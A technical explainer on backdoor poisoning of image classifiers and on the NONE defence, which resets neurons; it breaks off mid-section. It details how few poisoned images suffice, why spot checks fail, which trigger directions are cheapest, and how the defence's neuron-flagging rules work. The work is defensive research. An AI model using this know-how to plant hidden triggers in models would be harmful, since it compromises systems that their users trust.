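# Neuron-resetting and hyperplane-based defences against single-trigger backdoors, and what they cost in convergence and accuracy

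## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can change

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a behaviour that a neural network learns and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. A backdoored image classifier works about as well as any other on ordinary pictures, but when the trigger is present it gives a label that the attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, an early example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on tampered data, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

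One family of defences assumes that a trigger has a linear effect on a network, so that every triggered example lies in a flat region of the inputs (or of the network's internal features) and a small number of neurons respond to that region. A defender who can find those neurons can reset them and continue training. The central example is NONE, short for "non-linearity", which *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) introduced together with a theorem linking one trigger to one hyperplane.

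### One patch on 2,500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 50,000 colour training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker might paste a 3×3 patch, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, onto 2,500 of these photographs and relabel them all as airplanes. The poisoning rate, or the share of training images altered, is then 5%, and about a third of the images labelled "airplane" show something else with a patch on it.

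Training rewards a network for matching the labels it gets. The patch predicts the label "airplane" perfectly and is much easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn and tracked the training error separately on clean and triggered images. The error fell faster on triggered images for every attack, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

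Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label. Wang and colleagues use the 5% patch attack as their default, with ResNet18, a common image network, as the victim. Without any defence, they measured 94.10% clean accuracy and 100% ASR. The same network reached 94.83% clean accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. A customer who checked only clean accuracy would see a difference of 0.73 percentage points and have no reason to worry.

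An ASR computed over the whole test set overstates the attack's success, because it includes images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10's test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 of them airplanes. If the target class is airplane, a network with no backdoor and 94% accuracy would show an ASR above 9% just by classifying patched airplanes correctly. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) therefore count only images from outside the target class. Wang and colleagues define the rate over "all generated backdoor samples", which is ambiguous, but they report rates near 1% for defended networks, so they almost certainly excluded the target class too.

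In one passage, the paper describes the default CIFAR-10 patch as fixed, and in another as moving around the image. It reports results for both versions, and without a defence they barely differ (94.24% and 99.99% for the fixed patch). The distinction matters more for theory, because a moving patch is strictly a family of triggers with one mask per position.

An attacker also needs less than 5%. Wang and colleagues measured 100% ASR at 0.5%, or 250 images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, achieved an ASR above 90% against a face-recognition system with around 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000. A random sample of 1,000 images from that set would most likely contain no poisoned images, so spot checks by hand offer little protection.

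### The trigger as a formula

For patches, the usual notation is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values and x' is the triggered version. The mask m has a 1 wherever the trigger replaces a pixel and a 0 elsewhere, t gives the new values, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Take a four-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9), with 0 for black and 1 for white. Let the trigger turn the third pixel white and the fourth black, so that m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and t = (0, 0, 1, 0). The first two entries of t make no difference, because the mask multiplies them by zero. Then

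x' = (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0).

A second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4), becomes (0.8, 0.1, 1, 0). The last two pixels always end up at 1 and 0, while the first two can vary. All images with those two values fixed form a flat set, and the hyperplane theorem is based on this observation.

The mask can also take values between 0 and 1. With m = 0.2 everywhere and the same t, the first image becomes (0.16, 0.56, 0.6, 0.72), so the trigger is a faint overlay. No pixel now has a fixed value, so the simple geometric picture no longer applies.

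### Neurons, ReLU and training

Each neuron in a network multiplies every value it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a learned constant, the bias. The result is its pre-activation, z = w·x + b. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The most common one in image networks is ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

A neuron with weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and a bias of −0.5 detects this trigger. Its pre-activations on the two clean four-pixel images are −0.9 and −0.6, so it outputs 0 for both. On both patched versions, its pre-activation is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it outputs 0.5.

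Real networks develop such detectors. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% without the boost to 45.1% with it, so the neurons did carry the backdoor. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. I read that as a warning for anyone who plans to wipe such neurons, because they may also carry some ordinary features.

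A ReLU neuron passes its pre-activation along unchanged when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network computes its class scores from the pixels with a single linear formula. Changing the image enough to switch a neuron on or off changes the formula, so the network is piecewise linear, and all its nonlinearity comes from this switching. A neuron whose pre-activation is positive for nearly every input almost never switches and adds almost no nonlinearity, which Wang and colleagues treat as the sign of a compromised neuron.

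Training starts from random initial weights. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of images, computes a loss (a number that is large when the predictions are wrong) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. One pass through the data is an epoch, which takes 391 steps for 50,000 images in batches of 128. Training has converged when further epochs hardly change the loss. A high learning rate speeds up convergence but can overshoot good weights, so many people start high and lower the rate during training. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, began at 0.01 and divided the rate by ten after every 100 epochs.

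Resetting a neuron means replacing its weights with fresh initial values or zeros while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The network then needs more training before the neuron is useful again. If the poisoned images are still in the data, the neuron can relearn the trigger, so a defender who resets during training must also deal with those images. In a convolutional layer, neurons at different positions in the image share one set of weights, called a filter, so resetting one neuron resets them all.

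### The attacks that recur

Defence papers test against a fairly stable set of attacks:

- BadNets is the patch attack described above, with false labels and usually one target class.
- Blend mixes a whole second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the image. Chen and colleagues write it as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the second picture and α its strength.
- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* by Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), adds a faint wave of brightness, Δ·sin(2πjf/w) at column j of an image w pixels wide. Δ sets the strength and f the number of waves. The attacker alters only images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
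- WaNet bends the image slightly with one fixed, smooth distortion. In Nguyen and Tran's inspection test people misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for the older attacks.
- The label-consistent attack puts a patch on correctly labelled images of the target class, after first distorting them so that they are hard to classify. Turner and colleagues found that the distortion is essential: without it, a network can recognise the object and has little reason to learn the patch.
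- The label-specific attack uses one trigger but sends each class to a different target, typically class i to class i + 1. The network has to recognise the object first and then shift the answer.
- A natural backdoor needs no attacker at training time. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 of them in 56 ordinary downloaded models. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images to a single class.

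(The name "label-specific" is not stable across papers. Tao and colleagues use it for an attack that moves one victim class to one target class.)

Only the plain patch attacks fit the formula with a mask of zeros and ones. Blend needs a fractional mask, SIG adds to pixels instead of replacing them, and WaNet moves them. Good results against those three are therefore evidence that a defence works outside the cases its theory covers, but they don't confirm the theory. An attacker can also plant several triggers at once, as Barni and colleagues did with two target digits.

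### Two defenders

Some defenders train the model themselves on data they cannot be sure is clean, perhaps because they scraped it from the web or bought it. They control every step of training, but they have no clean set and do not know how many images carry a trigger, if any do. Li and colleagues describe this setting for anti-backdoor learning, and Wang and colleagues assume much the same for NONE. The defender's main advantage is having any triggered images in the training data, although they are not marked. The defender can record how every neuron responds to every image, drop suspicious images, reset neurons and keep training.

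Other defenders receive a finished model from someone else. Nguyen and Tran had this situation in mind for WaNet, where the attacker trains the model and delivers it. The defender can often read the weights and may have a few clean images, but has neither the training data nor any example of the trigger. Because they cannot observe how neurons respond to the trigger, they have to guess which neurons carry the backdoor from the model's behaviour on clean images, or search for a pattern that acts like a trigger.

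The rival methods in the comparisons divide along the same line.

| Defence | What the defender needs | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NONE | Control of training | Finds suspect neurons and images, drops the images, resets the neurons |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | Control of training | Sets aside the images learned fastest, then trains the network to unlearn them |
| Activation clustering (AC) | The training data and control of training | Groups images by the neuron activity they cause and discards the suspicious group |
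| DP-SGD | Control of training | Limits how far any one image can move the weights, and adds noise |
| DBD | Control of training | Learns features without labels first, then trains the final layers, then fine-tunes the whole network |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | A finished model and clean images | Retrains the model to match the internal attention patterns of a copy tuned on clean images |
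| Fine-pruning | A finished model and clean images | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images |

ABL, the closest rival to NONE, treats images that the network learns unusually fast as poisoned. Li and colleagues hold the loss on each training image near a threshold of 0.5 during the early epochs. The loss on triggered images tends to fall below this threshold anyway, and the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Later training raises the loss on that 1% and lowers it on the rest. Label-specific attacks are hard for ABL to handle, because the network must learn the ordinary classes before it can learn the trigger's effect.

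A trainer who has some clean images can train first and repair the model afterwards, but someone with only a finished model cannot go back and run NONE or ABL. Needing clean images is also a constraint, and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a later proposal for training on poisoned data, still treats it as a problem to solve. These different requirements make some published comparisons uneven. Wang and colleagues put NAD in the same tables as NONE, although only NAD needs clean images and only NONE needs control of training.

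## Why one trigger corresponds to one flat region, and what the proof assumes

In the four-pixel example, pasting the trigger fixed the last two pixels and left the first two free. Wang and colleagues built a theorem on this observation, numbered 3.3 in their paper. It concerns an idealised backdoor with two properties:

- A backdoor is complete if every possible input with the trigger gets the target label.
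- It is precise if no other trigger works. For any different pair (m′, t′), an input that did not have the target label before pasting must not have it afterwards.

The theorem is that a backdoor with trigger (m, t) is complete and precise if and only if its region is the set of inputs that satisfy

Ax = b, where A = diag(m) and b = At,

and it has no other region. A region here is a set of inputs that all get the target label, and diag(m) is a square matrix with the mask along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying an input by A keeps the values under the mask and sets the rest to zero. The equation therefore only requires the masked pixels to have the trigger's values. (An earlier version of the paper has "accurate" instead of "precise", and a remark after the proof swaps the meanings of the two terms.)

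### The proof in three dimensions

Suppose an input is three numbers (x, y, z) and the trigger sets z to 0.6. Then m = (0, 0, 1) and t = (0, 0, 0.6), so Ax = b reduces to z = 0.6, which is a horizontal plane.

The first step of the proof is that every triggered input lies in this plane. Pasting moves (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) straight up to (0.2, 0.7, 0.6), for example. In general, substituting the trigger formula into the equation gives

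Ax′ − b = A(I − A)x + A²t − At,

where I is the identity matrix. All entries of the mask are 0 or 1, so A² = A and A(I − A) = 0. The right-hand side is then zero whatever x was.

Every point in the plane is also a triggered input. For example, pasting the trigger onto (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.6), as does pasting it onto (0.2, 0.7, 0.6) itself. So the triggered inputs and the plane are the same set.

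This step is the first to involve the network. If the backdoor is complete, the network gives the target label to every point on the plane. If some other flat set A′x = b′ also had that label throughout, its mask and values would be a second working trigger, which would contradict precision. The last step proves the converse. If the plane is the only flat set with that label throughout, every triggered input gets the target label and no other trigger works.

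The theory also covers natural backdoors because of this backward direction. If a network gives every point on the plane z = 0.6 the same label after ordinary training, anyone who finds the plane can produce that label by setting an input's z to 0.6.

The first two steps depend only on how pasting works, and the last two mostly follow from the definitions. The argument doesn't use weights, ReLU or training, so it would apply equally to a decision tree or a lookup table. A defender needs separate evidence to tell whether a few neurons carry the backdoor.

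### Testing the definitions

Wang and colleagues do not discuss the consequences in this part, which are deductions from their definitions.

Strictly, a hyperplane is the set of points that satisfy one linear equation, and it has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The system Ax = b has one equation for each masked value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a 3×3 colour patch fixes 27 of them, which leaves a flat set of 3,045 dimensions. The set is a true hyperplane only when the mask covers a single value, as with the paper's one-pixel trigger on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits.

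A hyperplane cuts a space in two, so it can act as a boundary between labels. A set with 27 fewer dimensions cannot, just as a wire strung across a room does not divide the room. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a hyperplane with backdoor behaviour on one side and clean behaviour on the other, which is a different claim from saying that all triggered inputs lie inside the hyperplane.

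For some patches, both claims hold. The trigger-detecting neuron from the four-pixel example switches on when the third pixel exceeds the fourth by more than 0.5, and all triggered images are on the side of that boundary where it is on. This works because the trigger uses extreme values, pure white and pure black. If the trigger instead sets one pixel to a mid-grey 0.6, inputs with 0.5 and 0.7 at that pixel lie on either side of the triggered ones, so no single boundary can isolate them and a network would need at least two ReLU neurons to do so.

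Precision is a bigger problem, because no backdoor can be both complete and precise in a network that uses at least two labels. Adding one more white pixel to the original patch formally makes a different trigger, but every image that carries it also carries the original, so a complete backdoor has to give it the target label. Similarly, if m′ covers the entire image and t′ is a photograph of an airplane, pasting this trigger onto a cat replaces the cat with an airplane, and the network labels the image "airplane". As written, the theorem is true only because both sides of its "if and only if" are always false.

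Even without these trick triggers, the region must in practice have some thickness rather than being exactly flat, because a ReLU network's class scores change continuously with the pixels. If the target label clearly scores highest on a triggered image, it will still score highest when one trigger pixel drops from 1 to 0.999.

A workable definition of precision would compare the trigger only with patches of similar size that differ from it noticeably and do not contain it. Precision would then mean that no unrelated patch activates the backdoor, which is a reasonable requirement. The geometric claim would still hold, because the triggered inputs form the set Ax = b for any mask of zeros and ones.

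Completeness is logically harmless but very demanding, because the paper lets inputs be any list of real numbers. The flat set therefore includes random noise with the trigger patch, and patched images with pixel values far outside the normal range. An ASR of 100% on several thousand test photographs is no evidence about how the model treats such inputs.

The proof also requires a mask of zeros and ones. With m = 0.2 everywhere, as in a faint blend, A(I − A) is not zero, so the proof's first equation leaves a remainder of 0.16(x − t). The set Ax = b shrinks to the single point x = t, while the blended images still vary in all 3,072 directions. SIG adds the same wave to every image, so its images also vary in every direction, apart from clipping at black and white. Neither attack produces a flat region in pixel space, so a linear account of them must use the network's internal features.

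### Where the single-trigger assumption comes from

Suppose a network has two backdoors, one triggered by z = 0.6 and one by x = 0.9. The triggered inputs fill two planes. The point (0.2, 0.7, 0.6) is on the first plane and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) is on the second, but their midpoint (0.55, 0.4, 0.45) is on neither. The union of the two planes is therefore not flat, and no single choice of A and b describes it.

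This is the origin of the single-trigger assumption, that a model has one trigger and therefore one flat region to find. The theorem relies on this assumption when it requires precision, which a second trigger violates by definition. A second trigger can also violate completeness. If a patch in one corner triggers the label "airplane" and a patch in the opposite corner triggers "truck", an image with both patches can get only one of those labels, so the two backdoors cannot both be complete.

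A moving patch raises the same difficulty, because a 3×3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image at 30 × 30 = 900 positions, which gives 900 flat sets. If the paper's default patch does move, the main CIFAR-10 experiments fall outside the theorem. Success in those experiments would suggest that the defence still works when one pattern produces many regions, perhaps because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position. Unrelated patterns don't share a filter in this way, so only experiments with several triggers can show how well a defence works against them.

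The theorem doesn't apply to label-specific attacks either, but for a different reason. All the patched images still lie in one flat set, but the network divides that set among ten labels. For example, it classifies a patched cat as "deer" and a patched dog as "frog".

Zhang and colleagues call something similar "conditional linearity". They use the name label-specific for an attack on one victim class, and describe the model as highly linear for inputs from that class but not for others. They also report low linearity for composite attacks, in which ordinary features appearing together serve as the trigger. (The same study measured linearity across 14 attacks.)

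### From perfect to approximate backdoors

Wang and colleagues accept that no real backdoor is perfect, and they relax both properties. The planted trigger may work less than 100% of the time, and a slightly different trigger may also work with a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. If T is the ideal flat region and T′ the region the network really learned, they state that

|T′ ∩ T| / |T| = ASR.

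In words, the ASR is the share of the ideal region that the learned region covers. This is correct only if "share" means the share of realistic images, because measured by volume, the flat set is infinite and mostly noise.

The ratio also doesn't measure how far the learned region extends beyond the flat one. A network that classified every input as "airplane" would cover the whole flat region and score 100%, though it would have nothing resembling a flat backdoor. The relaxation is therefore a usable substitute for completeness, but it has no comparable measure for precision.

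To see what a learned region looks like, they trained a small network, with five layers of 100 ReLU neurons, on points in a plane that formed five round clusters, one per class. The trigger set the second coordinate to 0.6, with class 3 as the target, so the ideal region was a straight horizontal line. They poisoned 7.5%, 10% and 15% of the data and coloured the plane by predicted label. In each case, a band of the target colour appeared near the line, and the band came closer to the ideal region as the poisoning rate rose.

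This is decent evidence that a network can learn roughly the right shape, but the test is favourable. The mask covers exactly one coordinate, there are only two dimensions, and all three poisoning rates exceed the paper's 5% default for images. The comparison is also made by eye, without measuring the band's width.

They used the same toy data to explain why DP-SGD, which adds noise to training, might remove backdoors. The noisy training produced a much more tangled region and destroyed the straight band, but the resulting model also misclassified many clean points. The explanation does not carry over well to photographs. In their CIFAR-10 test with the patch attack, DP-SGD cut ResNet18's clean accuracy to 52.29% and left the ASR at 99.99%.

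### The separate claim about neurons

The defence depends on a second claim, which is empirical. If every pre-activation in a layer is positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged and the layer is linear. Wang and colleagues argue that triggered inputs push a large share of neurons into this linear range, and that this is how a network of nonlinear functions can produce a flat region.

The main evidence comes from two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and one backdoored with TrojanNet, a method that confines the backdoor to chosen neurons. When those neurons' pre-activations were plotted for clean and triggered inputs to both networks, only triggered inputs to the backdoored network produced the mass of positive values.

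The contrast is clear, but TrojanNet places the backdoor in a few known neurons by design. An attacker who only poisons data cannot choose which neurons hold the backdoor, so this experiment cannot show that ordinary poisoning concentrates it in the same way. Triggered inputs also produced higher activations in two other image networks, NiN and VGG16, and in the 14th to 17th layers of ResNet18. The claim predicts these higher activations, but they do not directly measure linearity.

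Whether a neuron looks linear also depends on which inputs are counted. A neuron that is off for clean images and on for triggered ones is linear within each group, but over the whole training set it is about as nonlinear as a ReLU neuron can be. If 5% of the images are poisoned, an ideal trigger detector would be on for only about 5% of the data, and a defender who looks for neurons that are on for nearly all inputs could miss it. How well the defence works therefore depends heavily on how it tests for linearity.

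Wang and colleagues also tried five activation functions, in ResNet18 networks with the default patch attack.

| Activation function | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, NONE | ASR, undefended | ASR, NONE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 94.10% | 93.62% | 100.00% | 1.07% |
| Leaky ReLU | 94.32% | 93.48% | 100.00% | 1.24% |
| ELU | 92.99% | 91.11% | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| Tanhshrink | 91.68% | 90.18% | 99.76% | 5.11% |
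| Softplus | 92.81% | 89.91% | 100.00% | 2.07% |

They class ELU, Softplus and Tanhshrink as nonlinear, and suspect that NONE still works with them because trained networks settle into highly linear ranges of these functions. That is plausible, but all five functions tested have such ranges. ReLU, Leaky ReLU and ELU are exactly straight for positive inputs, and Softplus and Tanhshrink become nearly straight as inputs grow. A function that levels off at large inputs, such as the sigmoid, would have been a harder test. The table shows how well the defence works, which is only indirect evidence of why it works.

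Zhang and colleagues restate the claim for ReLU-type networks with an ASR near 100%, saying that some hyperplane captures the backdoor behaviour early in training and persists while the network learns its ordinary task. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The ASR was still 100% at the end, while clean accuracy had risen from 73% to 91%. A backdoor can therefore outlast its poisoned data, which is a reason to alter neurons as well as drop poisoned images.

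### Why the trigger is easy to learn

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 approaches the question by studying how models simple enough to solve learn backdoors. All of it uses additive triggers, x + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α is the strength, and it proves nothing about pasted patches.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with weights f, trained to minimise

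½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x).

The first term penalises large weights. The second penalises every example that scores less than 1 on the correct side, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker adds one training example of length r in a direction u and gives it the target label. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of that example to any input.

If the clean data do not vary along u, as with a pixel that is always black, the weights split into two perpendicular parts, one fitted to the clean data and one to the poisoned example. The attack then leaves predictions on clean data unchanged, and the backdoor is certain to work if r > 1/√C.

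Let a be the weight along u. The objective depends on a only through ½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ar), which is minimized when a is the smaller of Cr and 1/r. Once r exceeds the threshold 1/√C, the weight is 1/r and the poisoned example gets a score of exactly 1.

This is the hyperplane picture at its cleanest. All clean inputs have the value zero along u and all triggered inputs share another value, so each group lies in its own true hyperplane. When the clean data do vary along u, the attacker needs

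r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of training examples, R bounds their length and τ bounds how closely any of them lines up with u. The result then holds with high probability. The required strength grows with n, so the poisoned example may be enormous compared with ordinary data, and the proof makes no promise that it would escape notice.

Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks, under stronger assumptions. The networks must be very wide and have no biases, start from random Gaussian weights and stay fairly close to them during training. Without biases, multiplying an input by α multiplies the output by α, so

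f(x + αxₚ) = α f(xₚ + x/α),

where xₚ is the poisoned example. For a large enough α, the original image hardly matters and the network responds as if it saw the trigger alone. That guarantees a successful attack, but by swamping the image, which is quite unlike nine pixels in a corner.

A stronger trigger in the training data is not always better for the attacker, however. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied regularised linear classifiers on two Gaussian clusters, with the number of input values growing in proportion to the number of examples. They assumed that the trigger direction is almost perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and held the strength of the test-time trigger fixed. For squared loss, the learned weight along the trigger is proportional to

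α / (p + qα²),

with p and q positive constants that do not depend on α. It rises, peaks and falls. The one-example calculation above has the same shape, with a peak at r = 1/√C. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy that a small weight is enough to classify them, and a small weight does little when the attacker later uses a modest trigger.

They also proved, again for squared loss, that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. This fits the flat-region account rather well, because an additive trigger shifts the whole cloud of data, and the shifted cloud is flattest along a direction with little spread. To test these effects beyond linear models, they trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning. Again, ASR peaked at a finite training strength, and triggers along low-variance directions worked best.

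The strongest challenge to a purely linear account comes from Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*. They solved a model with a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

trained by least squares on Gaussian clusters, with a trigger unrelated to the class difference. If β is fixed at zero, the model is linear, and the trigger strength needed for a given ASR grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the source class. If the neuron can use its quadratic term, the requirement grows only as π^(−1/4). An attacker who wants to poison 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times stronger in the first case and about 3.2 times stronger in the second.

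The saving comes from a nonlinear trigger detector. β is zero without poisoned examples and becomes nonzero with them. The ASR was 97% with the quadratic term and 15% without it, using means and variances estimated from MNIST images of 3s and 8s, 1% poisoning and a trigger strength of 1. The analysis assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

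(They write that triggers along high-variance directions are cheaper, but their formula implies the reverse. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, with T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) and Σ the covariance of the data. Along a principal direction with standard deviation s, T is 1/s, so less spread means a cheaper trigger, in agreement with Flynn and colleagues.)

The quadratic detector still depends on the input only through u·x, and all inputs with the same value of u·x form a hyperplane. The trigger can therefore correspond to a single linear direction even when the neuron's response along that direction is strongly nonlinear. This supports searching for a small number of neurons that are sensitive to one direction, but it gives less support to a defence that identifies those neurons by their lack of nonlinearity, because the most efficient detector in this model is nonlinear.

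## Finding suspect neurons and images during training, then resetting them

NONE begins with an ordinary training run on data that may contain triggered images. It makes no use of how fast the network learns each image, which is the signal behind ABL. Wang and colleagues consider that signal weak, because an attacker can get round it by poisoning slowly, and because it cannot help against a natural backdoor, which has no poisoned images to learn quickly. NONE looks instead at how each neuron responds across the training set. The procedure is:

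1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activation A of every neuron.
3. Flag each neuron with P(A ≥ 0) ≥ θ, where θ = 0.95. In practice, flag the top 3% of neurons in each layer.
4. Split each flagged neuron's activations into a low group B and a high group O with Jenks natural breaks, a method for finding the best place to cut a list of numbers.
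5. Standardise every activation a as (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of group B. Drop the images whose standardised value exceeds a threshold λ.
6. Replace the flagged neurons' weights with fresh initial values.
7. Train again on the remaining images.

To split the activations, the algorithm tries every possible cut and keeps the one with the lowest value of

√(σ_B² + σ_O²) / |μ_B − μ_O|.

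The top of this fraction is small when both groups are tight, and the bottom is large when they are far apart.

### One neuron and 1,000 images

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 50 of them triggered, and one neuron has the following pre-activations. (These are invented values, limited to a few levels so that the arithmetic is easy to check.)

| Images | Pre-activation | Number of images | Standardised value |
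| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | −0.5 | 20 | −2.7 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 464 | −0.9 |
| Clean | 1.5 | 464 | 1.0 |
| Triggered | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Triggered | 6 | 49 | 9.2 |

The neuron is non-negative on 980 images, so P(A ≥ 0) is 0.98 and the defender flags it. The list can be cut in four places. The cut between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.68, and the next two give 0.91 and 0.16. The cut between 3 and 6 gives the lowest ratio, 0.11, so group O holds 49 triggered images and group B holds the other 951. The standardised values in the last column are calculated from group B's mean of 0.97 and standard deviation of 0.55.

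With λ set to 3, the defender drops the 49 triggered images at 6 and the two clean images at 3. Only one of the remaining 949 images carries the trigger, so the poisoning rate falls from 5% to about 0.1%.

Dropping images doesn't change what the network has already learned, so NONE also resets the neuron. Before the reset, the detector for the four-pixel trigger output 0.5 on both patched images and 0 on both clean ones. Suppose the reset gives it weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0.1) and a bias of 0. Its outputs are then 0 and 0.11 on the patched images and 0 and 0.115 on the clean versions, so the patch makes almost no difference. Weights in later layers still turn this neuron's output into a higher score for the target label, but the network can adjust them in step 7.

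### Which neurons the published rule flags

The neuron in the example is on for almost every image and responds more strongly to the trigger. A neuron that is on only for triggered images gets a very different score. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, and let p_clean and p_trig be the shares of clean and triggered images on which the neuron is non-negative. Then

P(A ≥ 0) = (1 − ρ) · p_clean + ρ · p_trig.

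At 5% poisoning, an ideal trigger detector has p_clean = 0 and p_trig = 1, so it scores 0.05, far below 0.95. Ranking the neurons doesn't help either, because this detector would come near the bottom of its layer and the defender resets only the top 3%.

Under the formula, triggered images can change a neuron's score by at most 0.05. To reach 0.95, a neuron that is on for every triggered image must also be on for at least 94.7% of clean ones. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how the neuron behaves on clean images. The rule selects neurons that are nearly always on. Some of them may also carry the backdoor, but the rule does not favour those that do.

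This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' main evidence for their theory, a mass of positive pre-activations that came only from triggered inputs. Neurons with that pattern would score close to the poisoning rate.

Anyone implementing the rule has to settle two further details. One is the meaning of A. ReLU outputs are never negative, so P(A ≥ 0) would be 1 for every neuron if A meant the output, and the rule makes sense only for pre-activations. (A later passage in the paper has "larger than 0", which avoids the problem.)

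The other is how to get one number per image from a convolutional filter, which produces a grid of values. An early layer in a CIFAR-10 network typically has a 32×32 grid. The largest of its 1,024 values is positive for almost any image, so nearly every filter would pass the 0.95 test if the maximum were used. Averaging the values nearly erases the trigger's effect, because a 3×3 filter overlaps a 3×3 patch at no more than 25 of the 1,024 positions.

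### The rule behind the experiments

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a different rule, which they call an alternative implementation and say they used to evaluate their design. It sorts images by the probabilities in the network's final output. Images with a probability below λ_l = 0.1 form a low-confidence group, and those above λ_h = 0.9 form a high-confidence group. For each neuron, the defender measures the gap between its activations on the two groups, then flags the neurons with the largest gaps in each layer.

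The rule must use the probability of one particular label, not that of the network's top guess. With ten classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 0.1, and a rule based on the top guess would leave the low-confidence group empty. If the chosen label is the attacker's target, say "airplane", the high-confidence group contains real airplanes and patched images, and the low-confidence group contains nearly everything else. A defender who doesn't know the target would presumably have to try each label.

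Under this rule, an ideal trigger detector stands out because it is on for part of the high-confidence group and off for all of the low-confidence group, but a neuron that detects wings stands out too. The gap measures whether a neuron helps to separate one label from the rest, which is different from linearity, the property the paper says it measures.

The exact thresholds hardly matter. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.05% and 93.22% and ASR near 1% as λ_h ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 and λ_l from 0.1 to 0.7.

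The confidence rule more likely produced the published results. The appendix links it directly to the evaluation, and NONE would be unlikely to work so well if its rule ignored trigger detectors. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor can outlast its poisoned data, so filtering alone would probably not have been enough, and the resets must have hit neurons that mattered to the backdoor. However, the same appendix defines the resetting fraction by ranking neurons on the probability of a positive activation, so the paper is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues released their code, so anyone who plans to use NONE can check which ranking it computes.

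### When the resets happen

The reported settings for NONE suggest that it resets neurons in one round, or very few, after the network has mostly learned its task, although it is a training-time defence and its pseudocode includes an epoch counter. Wang and colleagues describe the training that follows a reset as fine-tuning. They chose a learning rate of 0.001 for NONE and ran it for five epochs because ASR did not fall further after the fifth.

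Their running times fit this reading. Ordinary training took 2,898 seconds for 100 epochs, or about 29 seconds per epoch, and NONE added 251 seconds, or fewer than nine epochs' worth. Five epochs of fine-tuning would take about 145 of those seconds and leave the rest for recording activations and finding breaks. If the defender recorded every activation after each of the 100 epochs, the added time would almost certainly be much longer.

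NONE can therefore also run on a model that someone else trained, provided the defender has the poisoned training data. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the attacker trained the network and the defender applied NONE afterwards.

### How accurately NONE filters images

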